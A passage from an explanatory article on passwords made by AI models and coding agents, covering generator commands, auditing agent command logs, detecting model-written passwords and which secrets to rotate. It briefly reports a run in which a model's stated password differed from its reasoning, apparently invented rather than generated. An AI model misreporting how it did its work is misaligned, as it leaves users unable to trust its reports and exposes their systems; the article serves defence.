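It takes 12 random bytes, or 96 bits, from the operating system's generator, which is a CSPRNG. The `base64` program then writes each group of 6 bits as one of 64 characters. This gives 16 characters, each independent of the others and equally likely to be any of the 64. Trying every possibility at 10 billion guesses per second would take about 250 billion years. The command `openssl rand -base64 12`, from the OpenSSL cryptography toolkit, gives a password of the same form and strength.

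The 64 characters include only two symbols, `+` and `/`, and about 60% of these passwords contain neither. If a website requires a symbol, the user can add an exclamation mark to the end, which doesn't change the password's entropy.

A developer who wants an agent to create the password should have it run the command without displaying the result:

```
(umask 077; head -c 12 /dev/random | base64 > db_password.txt)
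```

The first part makes the new file readable only by the user who creates it. The password goes straight into the file, from which the database or another program can read it. If the agent prints the password instead, even a perfectly random one is exposed to the AI company and to log files, just like a password that the model wrote itself. (An agent with the user's permissions could still open the file later, so important passwords belong in a vault, a separate program that controls access to secrets.)

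To check that an agent really used a generator, one has to read the record of the commands it ran, because its own description may be wrong. The record should include a command that uses `/dev/random`, `openssl rand`, `secrets` or an equivalent. A script with the finished password typed into it would mean that the model wrote the password and the computer only copied it. If the agent displayed the password, it should match the command's output exactly. In one of Irregular's runs with GPT-5.2-Codex, the password in the answer differed from the one in the reasoning, so the model had apparently written a new one.

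If there is no such record, the password itself can be a clue. Model-written passwords usually have no two neighboring characters of the same type. Only about one in 500 random 16-character base64 passwords has this pattern, so it is grounds for suspicion, though a password without it may still come from a model.

Developers can also put a rule about passwords in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that coding agents read before they start work. Irregular recommends this only as a supplement to technical controls, which is sensible because a single word changed the agents' behavior so much. Technical controls work regardless of the model's tendencies. For example, the deployment system can create every password itself and never accept one from the agent. GitGuardian's ggshield tool can scan Claude Code and Cursor activity for secrets, which should help catch passwords that an agent writes into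 files.

### Which passwords to replace

The most obvious passwords to replace are those that came from a chatbot and are still in use. They are both guessable and exposed, so the user should replace them even if they don't resemble the known patterns.

The next place to look is any project where an agent wrote the setup files. The model-written secrets in GitGuardian's scan of GitHub included encryption keys and passwords for outside services. One password, `x7QpL2n9V8F5`, was the default in a template that the automation tool Terraform used to create machines, so every machine made from it could have the same password. Default values in code, like the access key in Irregular's example, are also worth checking.

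If there are too many passwords to replace at once, the most urgent are those an attacker can guess at without limit. These include passwords for internet-facing servers that don't restrict login attempts, and passwords for encrypted files or backups, which an attacker can copy and try to unlock offline. The password for an internal test database can wait a little longer.

Editing the file is often not enough to replace a password or key. In the standard MariaDB setup for Docker, a system for packaging software, the root password in the configuration file takes effect only when the database first starts, so someone changing it later also has to change it in the database itself. Replacing an encryption key takes more work, because everything encrypted with the old key needs encrypting again with the new one. Anyone who guesses the old key will still be able to read old copies and backups.

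A password that an agent made with a secure generator isn't guessable, so replacing it is less urgent. It may still be worth replacing if it appeared in a chat and protects something important. If nobody knows how an agent made a password, replacing it is safest.
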